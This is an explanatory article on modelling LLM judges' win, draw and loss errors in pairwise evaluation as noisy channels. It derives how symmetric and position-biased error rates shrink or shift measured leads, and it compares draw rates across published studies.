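# Noisy-channel models of LLM judge errors: win, draw and loss probabilities in pairwise evaluation

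## What does it mean to treat a judge as a noisy channel?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to decide which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers rely on LLM judges to compare AI systems because human comparison is slow. On *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade one comparison. A judge is much faster, but it makes mistakes, and these affect any score computed from its verdicts.

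A noisy-channel model describes a judge's mistakes with a few probabilities. The name comes from communication theory, where a channel receives a message and outputs a copy that may contain errors. Here the message is the correct verdict on a pair of responses, and the copy is the verdict the judge returns.

### Verdicts and win rates

Suppose two systems, A and B, answer the same set of prompts. For each prompt, the judge reads both responses and returns a win, a draw or a loss for A. To average these verdicts into a win rate, the evaluator has to decide how much a draw counts. Evaluators commonly count it as half a win. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an estimate of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, instead uses a "win-tie rate", which counts a draw as a full success. If A wins 50% of the comparisons, draws 20% and loses 30%, it scores 60% when draws count as half a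 win and 70% under the win-tie rate.

The net preference is A's share of wins minus its share of losses, which is 20 percentage points in this example. It carries the same information as the half-credit win rate, which always equals 50% plus half the net preference. The net preference is more convenient for thinking about errors because a judge that picks sides by coin flip produces a net preference of zero on average, whichever systems it compares.

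### Errors as a table of counts

To count a judge's mistakes, an evaluator needs something to compare its verdicts with. The reference verdict is the win, draw or loss that the evaluator takes as true for a given pair, usually because human raters gave it. Pairs that carry both a reference verdict and a judge verdict form a calibration set. Here is an invented one with 200 pairs:

| | Reference: win | Reference: draw | Reference: loss | Total |
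|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: win | 75 | 5 | 3 | 83 |
| Judge: draw | 20 | 30 | 12 | 62 |
| Judge: loss | 5 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 | 200 |

Dividing each count by its column total gives a confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each judge verdict given each reference verdict. When A's response is truly better, this judge declares it the winner with probability 0.75, calls a draw with probability 0.20 and declares it the loser with probability 0.05.

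The column totals depend on how good the two systems are, but the proportions within each column are supposed to depend only on the judge. If they do, an evaluator can measure the proportions once and then calculate what the judge would return for any mix of true wins, draws and losses. In ordinary use there are no reference verdicts, so the evaluator sees only the right-hand column, with 83 wins and 55 losses. This gives a net preference of 14 points, compared with 20 from the reference verdicts.

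"Noise" is a slightly misleading word because it suggests that a judge's verdicts vary between runs, and many judges' verdicts hardly do. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs but had some of the worst systematic biases in the group. The 0.05 in the table is a share of pairs, not necessarily the chance that a second query would give a different answer, so repeating the query may remove very little of the error.

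Norman and colleagues measured position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second. They presented each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of verdicts for the first-shown response differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when four judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and on up to 53% for the least consistent.

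The effect of position bias on the confusion matrix depends on how the evaluator orders the responses. If the order is random, the bias adds errors in both directions. If A's response always comes first, a judge that favours the first slot makes errors in A's favour, and the "win" and "loss" columns are no longer mirror images.

### Why one agreement figure is too little

The usual way to report a judge's quality is the percentage of pairs on which it matches the reference. The judge in the table matches on 150 of 200 pairs, or 75%.

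Two other judges could have the same "draw" column and the same 75% agreement but make different errors when there is a true preference. The first never reverses a preference, so the 25 reference wins and 15 reference losses it gets wrong all become draws. It reports 80 wins, 70 draws and 50 losses, a net preference of 15 points. The second never calls a draw when there is a true preference, and reverses those 40 pairs instead. It reports 95 wins, 30 draws and 75 losses, a net preference of 10 points, which is half the true value. The reference win-tie rate is 70%, which the first judge overstates at 75% and the second understates at 62.5%.

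Turning a win into a draw lowers wins minus losses by one, and turning it into a loss lowers the difference by two. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) uses these weights to measure whether an evaluator's errors favour one of the two systems. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the same one-to-two ratio in its accuracy score, which gives full credit for a match, half for a draw against a decisive verdict and none for a reversal.

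The difference between a draw and a reversal matters for real judges too. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models pairs of search results in which human grades placed one passage above the other. They forced a choice in both presentation orders and counted contradictory answers as a draw. On their 2019 test set, Llama-3.2-3B picked the better passage slightly more often than Mistral-7B (57.6% of pairs against 56.5%), but it also picked the worse passage, a reversal, more often (10.4% against 7.9%). Correct wins minus reversals come to about 47 points for Llama and nearly 49 for Mistral, so Mistral preserves slightly more of the true preference despite its lower agreement with the human grades. For all four models, draws were far more common than reversals (32% to 45% of pairs, against 4% to 10%).

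Leaving draws out of the agreement figure mostly hides them. In *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on personalised emotional support, two of the LLM judges agreed on 66% of comparisons with draws included and 82% with draws excluded. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses, found that judges differ widely in how often they call a draw, and that this changes both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

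Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the human labels on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot comparisons, excluding pairs that humans had called a draw. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, so the correction for chance probably explains only part of the drop. If the reported kappa includes draws, they would explain much of the rest.

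### The formal definition

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, put the channel picture into precise terms. They define a preference metric as a function M that takes an input i and two outputs, o₁ and o₂, and returns one of three outcomes: ">" (a win for o₁), "=" (a draw) or "<" (a loss). A preference oracle Ω is a function of the same form whose outcome counts as the truth. The metric is "error-prone", in their sense, if fixed probabilities link the two:

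μ(c, c′) = Pr( M(i, o₁, o₂) = c | Ω(i, o₁, o₂) = c′ ), for every input i and all outputs o₁ and o₂.

Here c is the metric's outcome and c′ is the oracle's. Deriu and colleagues arrange these nine probabilities in a "mixture matrix" μ, more commonly called a confusion matrix. If the metric makes no errors, μ is the identity matrix. Each column sums to 1, so only six of the probabilities are free.

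If p lists the true shares of wins, draws and losses, the shares that the metric is expected to report are

p̂ = μp.

For the invented judge above, the first entry of p̂ is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.415, which is the 83 wins in 200 that the evaluator sees. Deriu and colleagues use a Bayesian model to estimate μ and p jointly.

The condition must hold "for every input", so once the oracle's outcome is known, nothing else about the prompt or the responses may change the odds of an error. A judge would have to be as reliable on a hard proof as on a simple summary. Deriu and colleagues ignore the difficulty of the input and list this as a limitation of their work. How close LLM judges come to meeting the condition is an empirical question.

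The definition dates from when automated evaluation mostly meant text metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and COMET, which give a translation or summary a numerical score. Deriu and colleagues tested the effect of simply trusting these metrics and declaring a winner whenever one system's wins significantly outnumbered its losses. The conclusions matched those of a human evaluation for only 47% of system pairs in the chatbot data, 55% in summarisation (judged on relevance) and 52% in translation. The most common error was declaring a difference where the human ratings showed no significant one.

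The definition applies unchanged when M is an LLM judge, because it doesn't depend on how M reaches its verdict. An LLM judge can return a draw outright, so the middle row of its matrix need not be empty. Older metrics almost never produced a draw, because two numerical scores are rarely identical. Von Däniken and colleagues describe a translation contest in which humans preferred the system Online-W in 24.1% of cases and JDExploreAcademy in 18.6%. COMET-22 scored Online-W higher in 57.5% of cases and JDExploreAcademy higher in 42.2%. Nearly all the draws had become wins for one system or the other, and because more of them went to Online-W, its lead grew from 5.5 to 15.3 percentage points.

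*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to LLM judges. Its main case has two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". If a judge correctly labels 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones, a system with a true score of 50% appears to score 60%, and a system with a true score of 90% appears to score 84%. The judge's errors therefore raise the weaker system's score and lower the stronger one's. For more than two categories, the paper uses a full confusion matrix, and with three categories its equation is the same as that of Deriu and colleagues.

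Deriu and colleagues rank two systems by comparing the share of wins with the share of losses, but they also have a reservation about this measure. In their example, one system wins 2% of comparisons, loses 1% and draws 97%. With enough comparisons, the difference between wins and losses becomes statistically significant, even though the two systems are equally good on almost every input. This problem would remain even if judge errors were corrected perfectly.

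### The reference is a convention

Nobody has access to the oracle, so in practice human ratings stand in for it. Deriu and colleagues themselves call this substitution a "strong assumption". Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements.

Raters disagree, often about draws. When Casu and colleagues had people compare 120 pairs of answers, 63% of the disagreements among the five annotators they kept were between a draw and a win for one answer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two human annotators gave the same verdict on only 47.4% of dialogue pairs, while the LLM judges matched the human ratings 59.0% of the time. The annotators called a draw in 22% of their ratings, while the two LLM judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Even the specialists who graded *GDPval* agreed with one another only 71%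 of the time, five percentage points more often than the automated grader agreed with them.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "ground-truth illusion", in which researchers pool conflicting ratings into one label and then treat that label as uniquely correct. In one of the paper's datasets, six people rated how well short notes described changes to software, and all six gave the same rating to 8.5% of the notes. The raters used a five-point scale, where exact agreement is harder to reach than in a choice between two responses, so the figure does not transfer directly to pairwise verdicts.

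The confusion matrix therefore measures how a judge departs from a particular group of raters and a particular rule for combining their votes. The same judge would have a different matrix with other raters. Some of its "errors" will be pairs that the raters got wrong, so even a judge more reliable than the raters would show errors. This isn't a problem if the evaluator only wants to predict what those raters would have decided on a larger set of prompts, but it is if someone reads the corrected win rate as a fact about which system is better.

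An alternative is to treat the human raters as noisy channels too. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives each human rater a separate confusion matrix and treats both human and LLM verdicts as imperfect observations of a hidden verdict. Because nobody ever observes the hidden verdict, the model needs a starting assumption about who tends to be right. *BayesJudge* assumes that a trained rater is more likely to report the hidden verdict than any other single verdict.

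## How can two numbers describe win, draw and loss errors?

The confusion matrix of a judge with three verdicts has six free parameters. Only two remain if we assume that the judge treats both systems alike and that the reference verdicts contain no draws. This model is simple enough to work out by hand how the judge's errors change the measured difference between two systems.

### From six parameters to three

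A judge is side-symmetric if its error rates stay the same when the names of systems A and B are swapped. The swap turns every win for A into a loss and every loss into a win, both in the reference and in the judge's verdicts, and leaves draws unchanged. A side-symmetric judge may make many mistakes, but it makes them at the same rates whichever system gave the better response.

Side symmetry puts three constraints on the matrix. The judge must be as likely to pick the better response when it comes from A as when it comes from B. It must also be as likely to reverse a preference for A as a preference for B. When the responses are equally good but the judge picks a winner, it must pick A as often as B.

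This leaves three free parameters. Let w, d and l be the probabilities that the judge makes the truly better response win, draw or lose, and let r be the probability that it calls a draw when the reference is a draw. The matrix becomes:

| | Reference: win | Reference: draw | Reference: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: win | w | (1 − r)/2 | l |
| Judge: draw | d | r | d |
| Judge: loss | l | (1 − r)/2 | w |

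w, d and l sum to 1, so only two of them are free, and r is the third free parameter. The invented judge with 200 calibration pairs has this form, with w = 0.75, d = 0.20, l = 0.05 and r = 0.75. Deriu and colleagues use a matrix of the same form to simulate an "ideal" metric, with w = 0.8, d = 0.1, l = 0.1 and r = 0.5.

### From three parameters to two

If every reference verdict is a win or a loss, the middle column is never used, so r is not needed. The judge can still call a draw, so w, d and l all remain, and two of them are free parameters.

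Communications engineers call this kind of channel the binary symmetric error and erasure channel. It delivers a single input bit correctly, flips it or erases it. Unlike a flip, an erasure is visible to the receiver. For a judge, a reversed preference is a flip and a draw is an erasure. LNTwww's *A1.3*, an exercise from an online tutorial on channel coding, derives two simpler channels from this one. Without erasures, it becomes the binary symmetric channel, which corresponds to a judge that never calls a draw (d = 0). Without flips, it becomes the binary erasure channel, which corresponds to a judge that never reverses a preference (l = 0).

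The English version, LNTwww's *Exercise 1.3*, also shows how the symmetry arises in a physical channel. The sender transmits +1 or −1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 shifts the value. A receiver that only checks whether the value is above or below zero makes an error 0.62% of the time. To allow erasures, the receiver needs two thresholds with a "no decision" zone between them. The thresholds must be equally far from zero, or the two symbols would have different error rates. With thresholds at −0.2 and +0.2 and the same noise, errors fall to about 0.14%, and about 2.1% of the symbols become erasures.

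Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, wrote down the same two-parameter form for a different purpose, the automatic labelling of training data. Their "labelling functions" are small programs that vote for one of two classes or abstain. One of their examples looks up a gene and a disease in a database to decide whether a sentence describes a causal link between them. Each function votes with probability β, and its vote is correct with probability α. In the notation for judges:

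w = βα, l = β(1 − α), d = 1 − β.

Some evaluators may find α and β easier to interpret than w and l, since they separate how often a judge decides from how often its decisions are right. Ratner and colleagues assumed β between 0.3 and 0.5 and α between 0.8 and 0.9 in their theoretical analysis, and described these ranges as roughly consistent with their experience. A labelling function with β in that range abstains on at least half of the items.

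A program's abstention means that it gave no verdict, while a judge's draw may mean that the two responses are equally good. If the reference has no draws, the mathematics is the same for both. A side-symmetric judge calls a draw with probability d whether A or B is better, so a draw gives no information about which is better.

### A worked example

Suppose a side-symmetric judge has w = 0.70, d = 0.18, l = 0.12 and r = 0.60. When the reference is a draw, it declares each side the winner 20% of the time. Suppose also that A truly wins 50% of the comparisons, draws 10% and loses 40%.

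The judge's wins for A come from three sources. It recognises 70% of the true wins, gives A 20% of the true draws, and reverses 12% of the true losses:

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.418.

The same calculation for the other two verdicts gives:

| | True share | Judge's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| Draw | 0.100 | 0.222 |
| A loses | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| Net preference | 0.100 | 0.058 |

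The share of draws more than doubles, and A's lead falls from 10 points to 5.8.

### Why the lead shrinks

The judge's errors have reduced the net preference to 58% of its true value, and 0.58 is also w minus l. This is true for any side-symmetric judge and any pair of systems. Let p₊, p₀ and p₋ be the true shares of wins, draws and losses for A. The expected shares of judge verdicts are:

wins: w p₊ + ½(1 − r) p₀ + l p₋

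losses: l p₊ + ½(1 − r) p₀ + w p₋

Subtracting the losses from the wins cancels the middle terms, because the wrongly decided draws go to both sides equally. What remains is:

observed net preference = (w − l)(p₊ − p₋).

The signal factor is w − l. The three invented judges with 75% agreement have signal factors of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.50, which is why they reported different leads.

If w is larger than l, the signal factor is positive and the system that is truly ahead stays ahead in expectation. This holds even if the judge picks the better response in fewer than half of the pairs. For example, a judge with w = 0.40, d = 0.30 and l = 0.30 has a signal factor of 0.10, so it still puts the right system ahead given enough comparisons. If w equals l, the verdicts contain no information about which system leads, and if w is smaller than l, the judge reverses the ranking.

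The result describes long-run averages, but a small sample can still give the wrong ranking. With 100 randomly chosen prompts, the judge in the worked example would put B ahead about 24% of the time, compared with about 13% for a perfect judge.

The signal factor also limits the average net preference a judge can report. Even if A gave the better response to every prompt, a judge with a signal factor of 0.58 would report a net preference of only 58 points on average. If it reports much more than that over many comparisons, its error rates for this pair of systems must differ from the assumed ones.

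Deriu and colleagues' simulated metric, which has a signal factor of 0.70, behaves as the proof predicts. They applied its error rates to about 11,000 summaries for each pair of summarisation systems. It found every significant difference that humans had found, and it never reversed one by significantly preferring the system humans had rated worse. The seven real metrics they tested on the same task (judging relevance) reversed 19% of system pairs on average. Over so many comparisons, a side-symmetric metric with w above l would almost never reverse a clear lead, so most of these reversals probably came from error rates that differed between the two systems.

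### Agreement, ties and the signal factor

A judge's accuracy on the pairs it decides can be a poor guide to its signal factor. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared five judges on a sample of 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same "sign agreement" with the reference (76.5% and 77.7%), but GPT-5.2 produced ties 24.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 59.7% of the time.

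For Claude Sonnet 4 the two percentages add up to more than 100%, so the agreement figure presumably leaves out ties. If so, and if the reference had no draws, GPT-5.2 has w of about 0.58 and l of about 0.18, while Claude Sonnet 4 has about 0.31 and 0.09. Their signal factors are then 0.40 and 0.22, which puts GPT-5.2 ahead, although Claude Sonnet 4 has slightly higher sign agreement. GPT-5.2 also has the higher "recovery" score in the paper, 69.4% to 47.7%, for picking the best of several responses.

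### What happens under other ways of counting draws

Counting a draw as half a win gives the same result, because that score depends only on the net preference. If S is A's true score under this rule, then:

observed score = ½ + (w − l)(S − ½).

The judge pulls the score towards 50% by the same factor. In the worked example, A's true score of 55% becomes 52.9%.

*LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play full chess games, scores models this way. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), a paper on ranking models from pairwise comparisons, mentions the same rule as a heuristic for handling ties.

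The win-tie rate counts a draw as a full success, so a judge that calls too many draws can make both systems look better than they are. In the worked example, A's rate rises from 60% to 64.0% and B's rises from 50% to 58.2%. The size of the change depends on d and r as well as the signal factor.

Some evaluators drop the judge's draws and calculate wins minus losses as a share of the decided comparisons. If the reference has no draws, the true net preference is then multiplied by (w − l)/(w + l), which is 0.71 for this judge. The lead looks larger than under half credit, but only because the evaluator divides the same difference by fewer comparisons. Correcting this score with w − l would overstate the lead.

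### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

A judge can be asymmetric in two senses. In the first, the better response has unequal chances of winning, drawing and losing. Any useful judge is asymmetric in this sense, because w has to be larger than l. In the second, the error rates depend on which system gave the better response. The judge in the worked example is asymmetric only in the first sense, because its values of w, d and l are unequal but it treats A and B alike.

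*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the term "asymmetric errors" for error rates that depend on the true label. In a pairwise comparison, the true label is the better system, so asymmetric errors violate side symmetry.

Allowing for this kind of asymmetry leads to another two-parameter model, in which the judge must always pick a winner. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to pairwise win rates. The sensitivity q₁ is the probability that the judge picks A when humans prefer A, and the specificity q₀ is the probability that it picks B when humans prefer B. If A's true win rate is θ, the expected observed win rate is:

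(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model but swaps the subscripts, so its q₀ is the judge's accuracy when the first system is better.

Rewriting the formula in terms of the net preference makes the difference from the side-symmetric model clear:

observed net preference = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true net preference + (q₁ − q₀).

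The errors still shrink the net preference, but they also add a constant, which is positive if the judge is more reliable when A is better. With the rates from Lee and colleagues' example, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a pairwise judge would multiply the true net preference by 0.6 and add 20 points. Even with unlimited comparisons, A would appear 20 points ahead of an equally good B, and B would need a true lead of more than 33 points for the judge to rank it first.

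| | Errors and erasures | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | win, draw, loss | win, loss |
| Free parameters | two of w, d and l | q₁ and q₀ |
| Error rates | the same for both systems | may differ between systems |
| Observed net preference | (w − l) × true | (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true + (q₁ − q₀) |
| Two equal systems | appear equal | appear q₁ − q₀ apart |

The models overlap when d = 0 and q₁ = q₀. The judge then has a single error rate, as in the binary symmetric channel. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) similarly notes that when the two rates are equal for a metric that labels single outputs as adequate or inadequate, their common value is the metric's accuracy. An evaluator can extend the one-parameter model with either draws or a difference between the systems. A model with both has four parameters, even if the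 reference has no draws.

Some test designs make a judge side-symmetric automatically. For three of their six datasets, Gao and colleagues did not know which model had written each response, so they simulated two systems by randomly assigning 80% of the human-preferred responses to one and 20% to the other. Because the assignment was random, the judge could not favour either system, and its two accuracies should be equal apart from sampling error. Those three datasets therefore can't show how a judge's accuracy differs between real systems.

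### Position bias and side symmetry

Suppose the judge from the worked example has a position bias towards the first response. When the better response is first, it wins with probability 0.80, draws with probability 0.15 and loses with probability 0.05. When it is second, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19. If each order occurs half the time, the averages are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12, as before.

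With random order, the judge is side-symmetric and A's true lead of 10 points appears as 5.8, as before. If A's response always comes first, the lead appears as 21.1 points. If it always comes second, A appears to be 9.5 points behind. These figures assume that the judge still splits its wrongly decided draws evenly. Randomising removes only the effect of position, so a judge that prefers A's writing style would still favour A in either slot.

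A side-symmetric judge can also look biased on a measure of favouritism. von Däniken and colleagues define their Favi-Score as the average change in wins minus losses per error, so it is zero when the errors leave that difference unchanged. In the worked example, 31% of the verdicts are errors and A's lead falls by 4.2 points, so the score is −0.135, which indicates favouritism towards B. The judge has the same error rates for both systems, but A has more true wins to lose. In one of von Däniken and colleagues' examples, a judge is right 60% of the time when the first system is better and only 40% when the second is, yet its score of −0.104 is closer to zero than the side-symmetric judge's.

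### What each simplification leaves out

The side-symmetry assumption removes the three parameters that could describe a lean towards one system. The shrinkage result holds under a slightly weaker assumption, that w − l is the same whichever system is better and that the judge picks each system equally often when it wrongly names a winner in a true draw. For example, the judge could call a draw 18% of the time when A is better and 30% when B is better, provided that w − l is 0.58 in both cases.

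A modest difference in the signal factor matters much more. If the factor is 0.52 when A is better and 0.65 when B is better, true win, draw and loss shares of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 give an observed net preference of 0.52 × 0.50 − 0.65 × 0.40 = 0. A's lead disappears, although the average signal factor is still about 0.58. The closer two systems are, the smaller the difference in the factor needed to hide or reverse the lead.

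The model with sensitivity and specificity keeps this difference but cannot represent the judge's draws. If the judge calls draws, an evaluator using this model has to force a choice, drop the draws or settle them by coin flip. For the judge in the worked example, coin flips would give an accuracy of 0.79 on pairs with a true preference, and dropping the draws would give 0.85. A reported accuracy is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator also says how they handled the draws.

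An evaluator who removes draws from the reference can no longer estimate r, and the other consequences depend on how the draws are removed. If the evaluator discards every pair that the raters called equal, the estimates of w, d and l remain valid for pairs with a true preference, but they do not predict how many draws the judge will call on the full set of prompts. In the worked example, they would predict 18% instead of 22.2%. The net preference is unaffected because r cancels out of it.

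Forcing the raters to choose a winner is riskier. When the responses are equally good, the raters' choice is close to a coin flip, and the judge can't be expected to match it. Suppose the raters in the worked example had to pick a winner on the 10% of pairs that are true draws. Among the pairs where they chose A, the judge would seem to have w of about 0.65 and l of about 0.13, instead of 0.70 and 0.12. If 30% of the pairs were true draws and A still led by 10 points, w would appear to be about 0.56. The measured error rates therefore depend on how often the two systems give equally good responses, even though the judge is the same.

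## Where do draws come from, and what do they tell us?

The two-parameter model treats every draw on a pair with a true preference as an erasure, whatever its cause. The cause matters in practice because the number of draws depends heavily on how the evaluator asks the question, and some draws hide a preference that the judge would state if asked differently.

### Four ways to get a draw

A judge may call a draw because it finds no difference between the responses, and the draw is correct if there is none. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs of answers with identical content and added source labels and similar decoration to one of them. The correct verdict was a draw, but when simply asked for its preference, GPT-5.5 picked the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on one question set.

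A judge may also call a draw because its instruction sets a high bar for naming a winner. Zhao and colleagues tested five increasingly strict instructions on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out part of the supporting evidence. The first instruction simply asked for a preference, and the other four were meant to stop judges from rewarding decoration. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. Under the fourth instruction, which puts correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a draw 28.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 21.0%. Under the strictest, which the paper treats as a stress test, the complete answer won only 11% to 15% of the time with these two judges and 2% with GPT-5.5. The incomplete answer almost never won, so nearly all the other verdicts were draws. GPT-5.5's signal factor on these pairs therefore fell from about 1.00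 to 0.02 with hardly any reversals. The commercial judges could still compare answers, since they reached at least 93% accuracy when one answer was plainly wrong.

Coarse scores are another source of draws. Some evaluators have the judge score each response separately, then record a draw if the scores are equal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* gave GPT-5 a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs, the scores were equal 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same responses directly, with a tie option, it called a tie on 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores were equal but the reference favored one response, GPT-5 named a winner in direct comparison 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. Most of these draws therefore came from the coarse scores and not from an inability to tell the responses apart. *TrustJudge* (2025)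 treats equal scores with a winner in direct comparison as an inconsistency in the judge.

Finally, an evaluator can create draws by showing the judge each pair in both orders and recording a draw if it contradicts itself, as Yu and colleagues did. In about 75% of these draws, the judge chose confidently both times, giving its choice a probability above 0.95 in each order.

### Folding two orders into one verdict

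The error rates of an order-swapped judge follow from its accuracy in each order. Let a₁ be the probability that the judge picks the better response when it comes first, and a₂ the probability when it comes second. Assume that the errors in the two calls are independent. The better response wins if both calls are right, loses if both are wrong and draws otherwise:

w = a₁a₂

d = a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂

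l = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

A judge with a₁ = 0.85 and a₂ = 0.65 has a clear position bias towards the first response. The formulas give w = 0.5525, d = 0.395 and l = 0.0525. Multiplying out the expression for l and subtracting it from w leaves a simple result:

w − l = a₁ + a₂ − 1.

The signal factor here is 0.50. A single call in random order would be right 75% of the time and wrong 25%, so its signal factor is also 0.50. The second call reduces reversals from 25% to about 5%, but it also turns many correct verdicts into draws, and the two effects cancel.

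The result for w − l holds even if the calls are not independent. If a correct call counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the folded verdict is the average of the two calls, and the expected value of an average doesn't depend on how its parts are related. The number of draws does depend on it. With the same two accuracies, the rates could be any of these:

| Errors in the two orders | w | d | l | w − l |
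|---|---|---|---|---|
| never fall on the same pair | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| are independent | 0.5525 | 0.395 | 0.0525 | 0.50 |
| overlap as much as possible | 0.650 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.50 |

Real judges' errors often overlap more than independence allows. If a judge's two calls err independently with fixed accuracies, √w + √l cannot exceed 1. In the data of Yu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B exceed this limit on both test sets. On the 2019 set, Llama's w of 0.576 and l of 0.104 give a sum of 1.08. A judge with Llama's signal factor and independent errors would draw on at least 39% of pairs, but Llama drew on 32%. The errors probably overlap because some pairs are hard in either order. For these judges, the second call catches fewer errors than the formulas predict.

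Folding becomes more complicated if the judge can also call a draw within each call. The evaluator then needs a rule for pairs on which the judge names a winner in one order and calls a draw in the other. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, GPT-5-mini had an "Equal" option and read the news article before the two summaries. Its verdicts on 1,200 pairs break down as follows:

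| Outcome over the two orders | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same summary wins twice | 48.2% |
| Equal twice | 12.6% |
| Equal once, a winner once | 26.4% |
| A different summary wins each time | 12.8% |

For the same judge and summaries, an evaluator would report a draw rate of 12.6% by counting a draw only when the judge outputs "Equal" twice, or 51.8% by counting one whenever there is no consistent winner.

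The repeated "Equal" verdicts may also mean something different from the flips. In the same study, pairs that judges called equal twice had more similar texts than pairs that received a winner in both orders (the average cosine similarity of their embeddings was 0.893, against 0.865). When judges had to pick a winner, the pairs on which they flipped were hardly more similar than the rest (0.876 against 0.868). *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that inconsistent verdicts concentrate on close pairs, but it measures closeness by the gap in rank between the items. The findings are compatible because two summaries can use very similar words and still differ in quality.

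### How much draw rates vary

Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 comparisons from Search Arena, a platform where people compare AI systems that search the web. The judge saw each pair once, in random order, and could call a tie. Its draw rate was one of the lowest among these studies:

| Study | Judges and material | What counts as a draw | Draw rate |
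|---|---|---|---|
| Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues | GPT-4.1, web-search answers | a stated tie | 4.25% |
| *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* | GPT-5, chatbot answers | a stated tie | 3.9% |
| the same | the same | equal scores | 59.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | four small open models, passages of unequal relevance | a flip between orders | 24–45% |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | four judges, news summaries | a stated "Equal", per call | 0–26% |
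| Zhao and colleagues | three commercial judges, pairs with a moderate quality gap | a stated tie under the strictest instruction | about 85–98% |

The lower end of Yu and colleagues' range of draw rates, 23.8%, is probably too low. It comes from Llama on the 2020 test set, where the printed shares of correct choices, draws and reversals add up to only 94%. A draw rate of 29.8% would bring the total to 100%.

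These figures can't be used to compare the judges, because the studies used different material and definitions. The most informative comparison is within the GPT-5 study, where the draw rate changed fifteenfold even though the judge and the pairs stayed the same. When draws count as half right, GPT-5 was right on 60.5% of pairs with scores and 80.6% with direct comparison. The signal factor is twice this accuracy, as a proportion, minus one, so it rose from about 0.21 to 0.61. The sample included 500 very easy pairs, which raised both values.

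The judge instruction partly explains GPT-4.1's low draw rate in Search Arena, because it reserved a tie for responses that cite the same sources and give nearly identical information. People had a looser standard. They called 20.5% of the comparisons a tie and judged both responses bad in another 11.4%. On these pairs, GPT-4.1 called a tie about 9% of the time, so its r is roughly 0.09.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also tested a method that lists the facts a good answer should contain, called nuggets, and scores each response by how many it supports. The method records a draw if the two scores differ by no more than 0.07. It contradicted a human preference on 817 pairs, compared with 1,102 for GPT-4.1. The paper presents the extra reversals as a cost of GPT-4.1's reluctance to call ties. Its counts allow a fuller comparison on the 3,475 pairs for which people had a preference:

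| | w | d | l | w − l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.661 | 0.022 | 0.317 | 0.34 |
| Nugget method | 0.536 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.30 |

The nugget method made 285 fewer reversals than GPT-4.1 but also 436 fewer correct choices. GPT-4.1 therefore has the higher signal factor and would preserve slightly more of a true lead. A low reversal count alone is little evidence of a judge's quality, because a judge that always calls a draw makes no reversals.

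### What a human draw means

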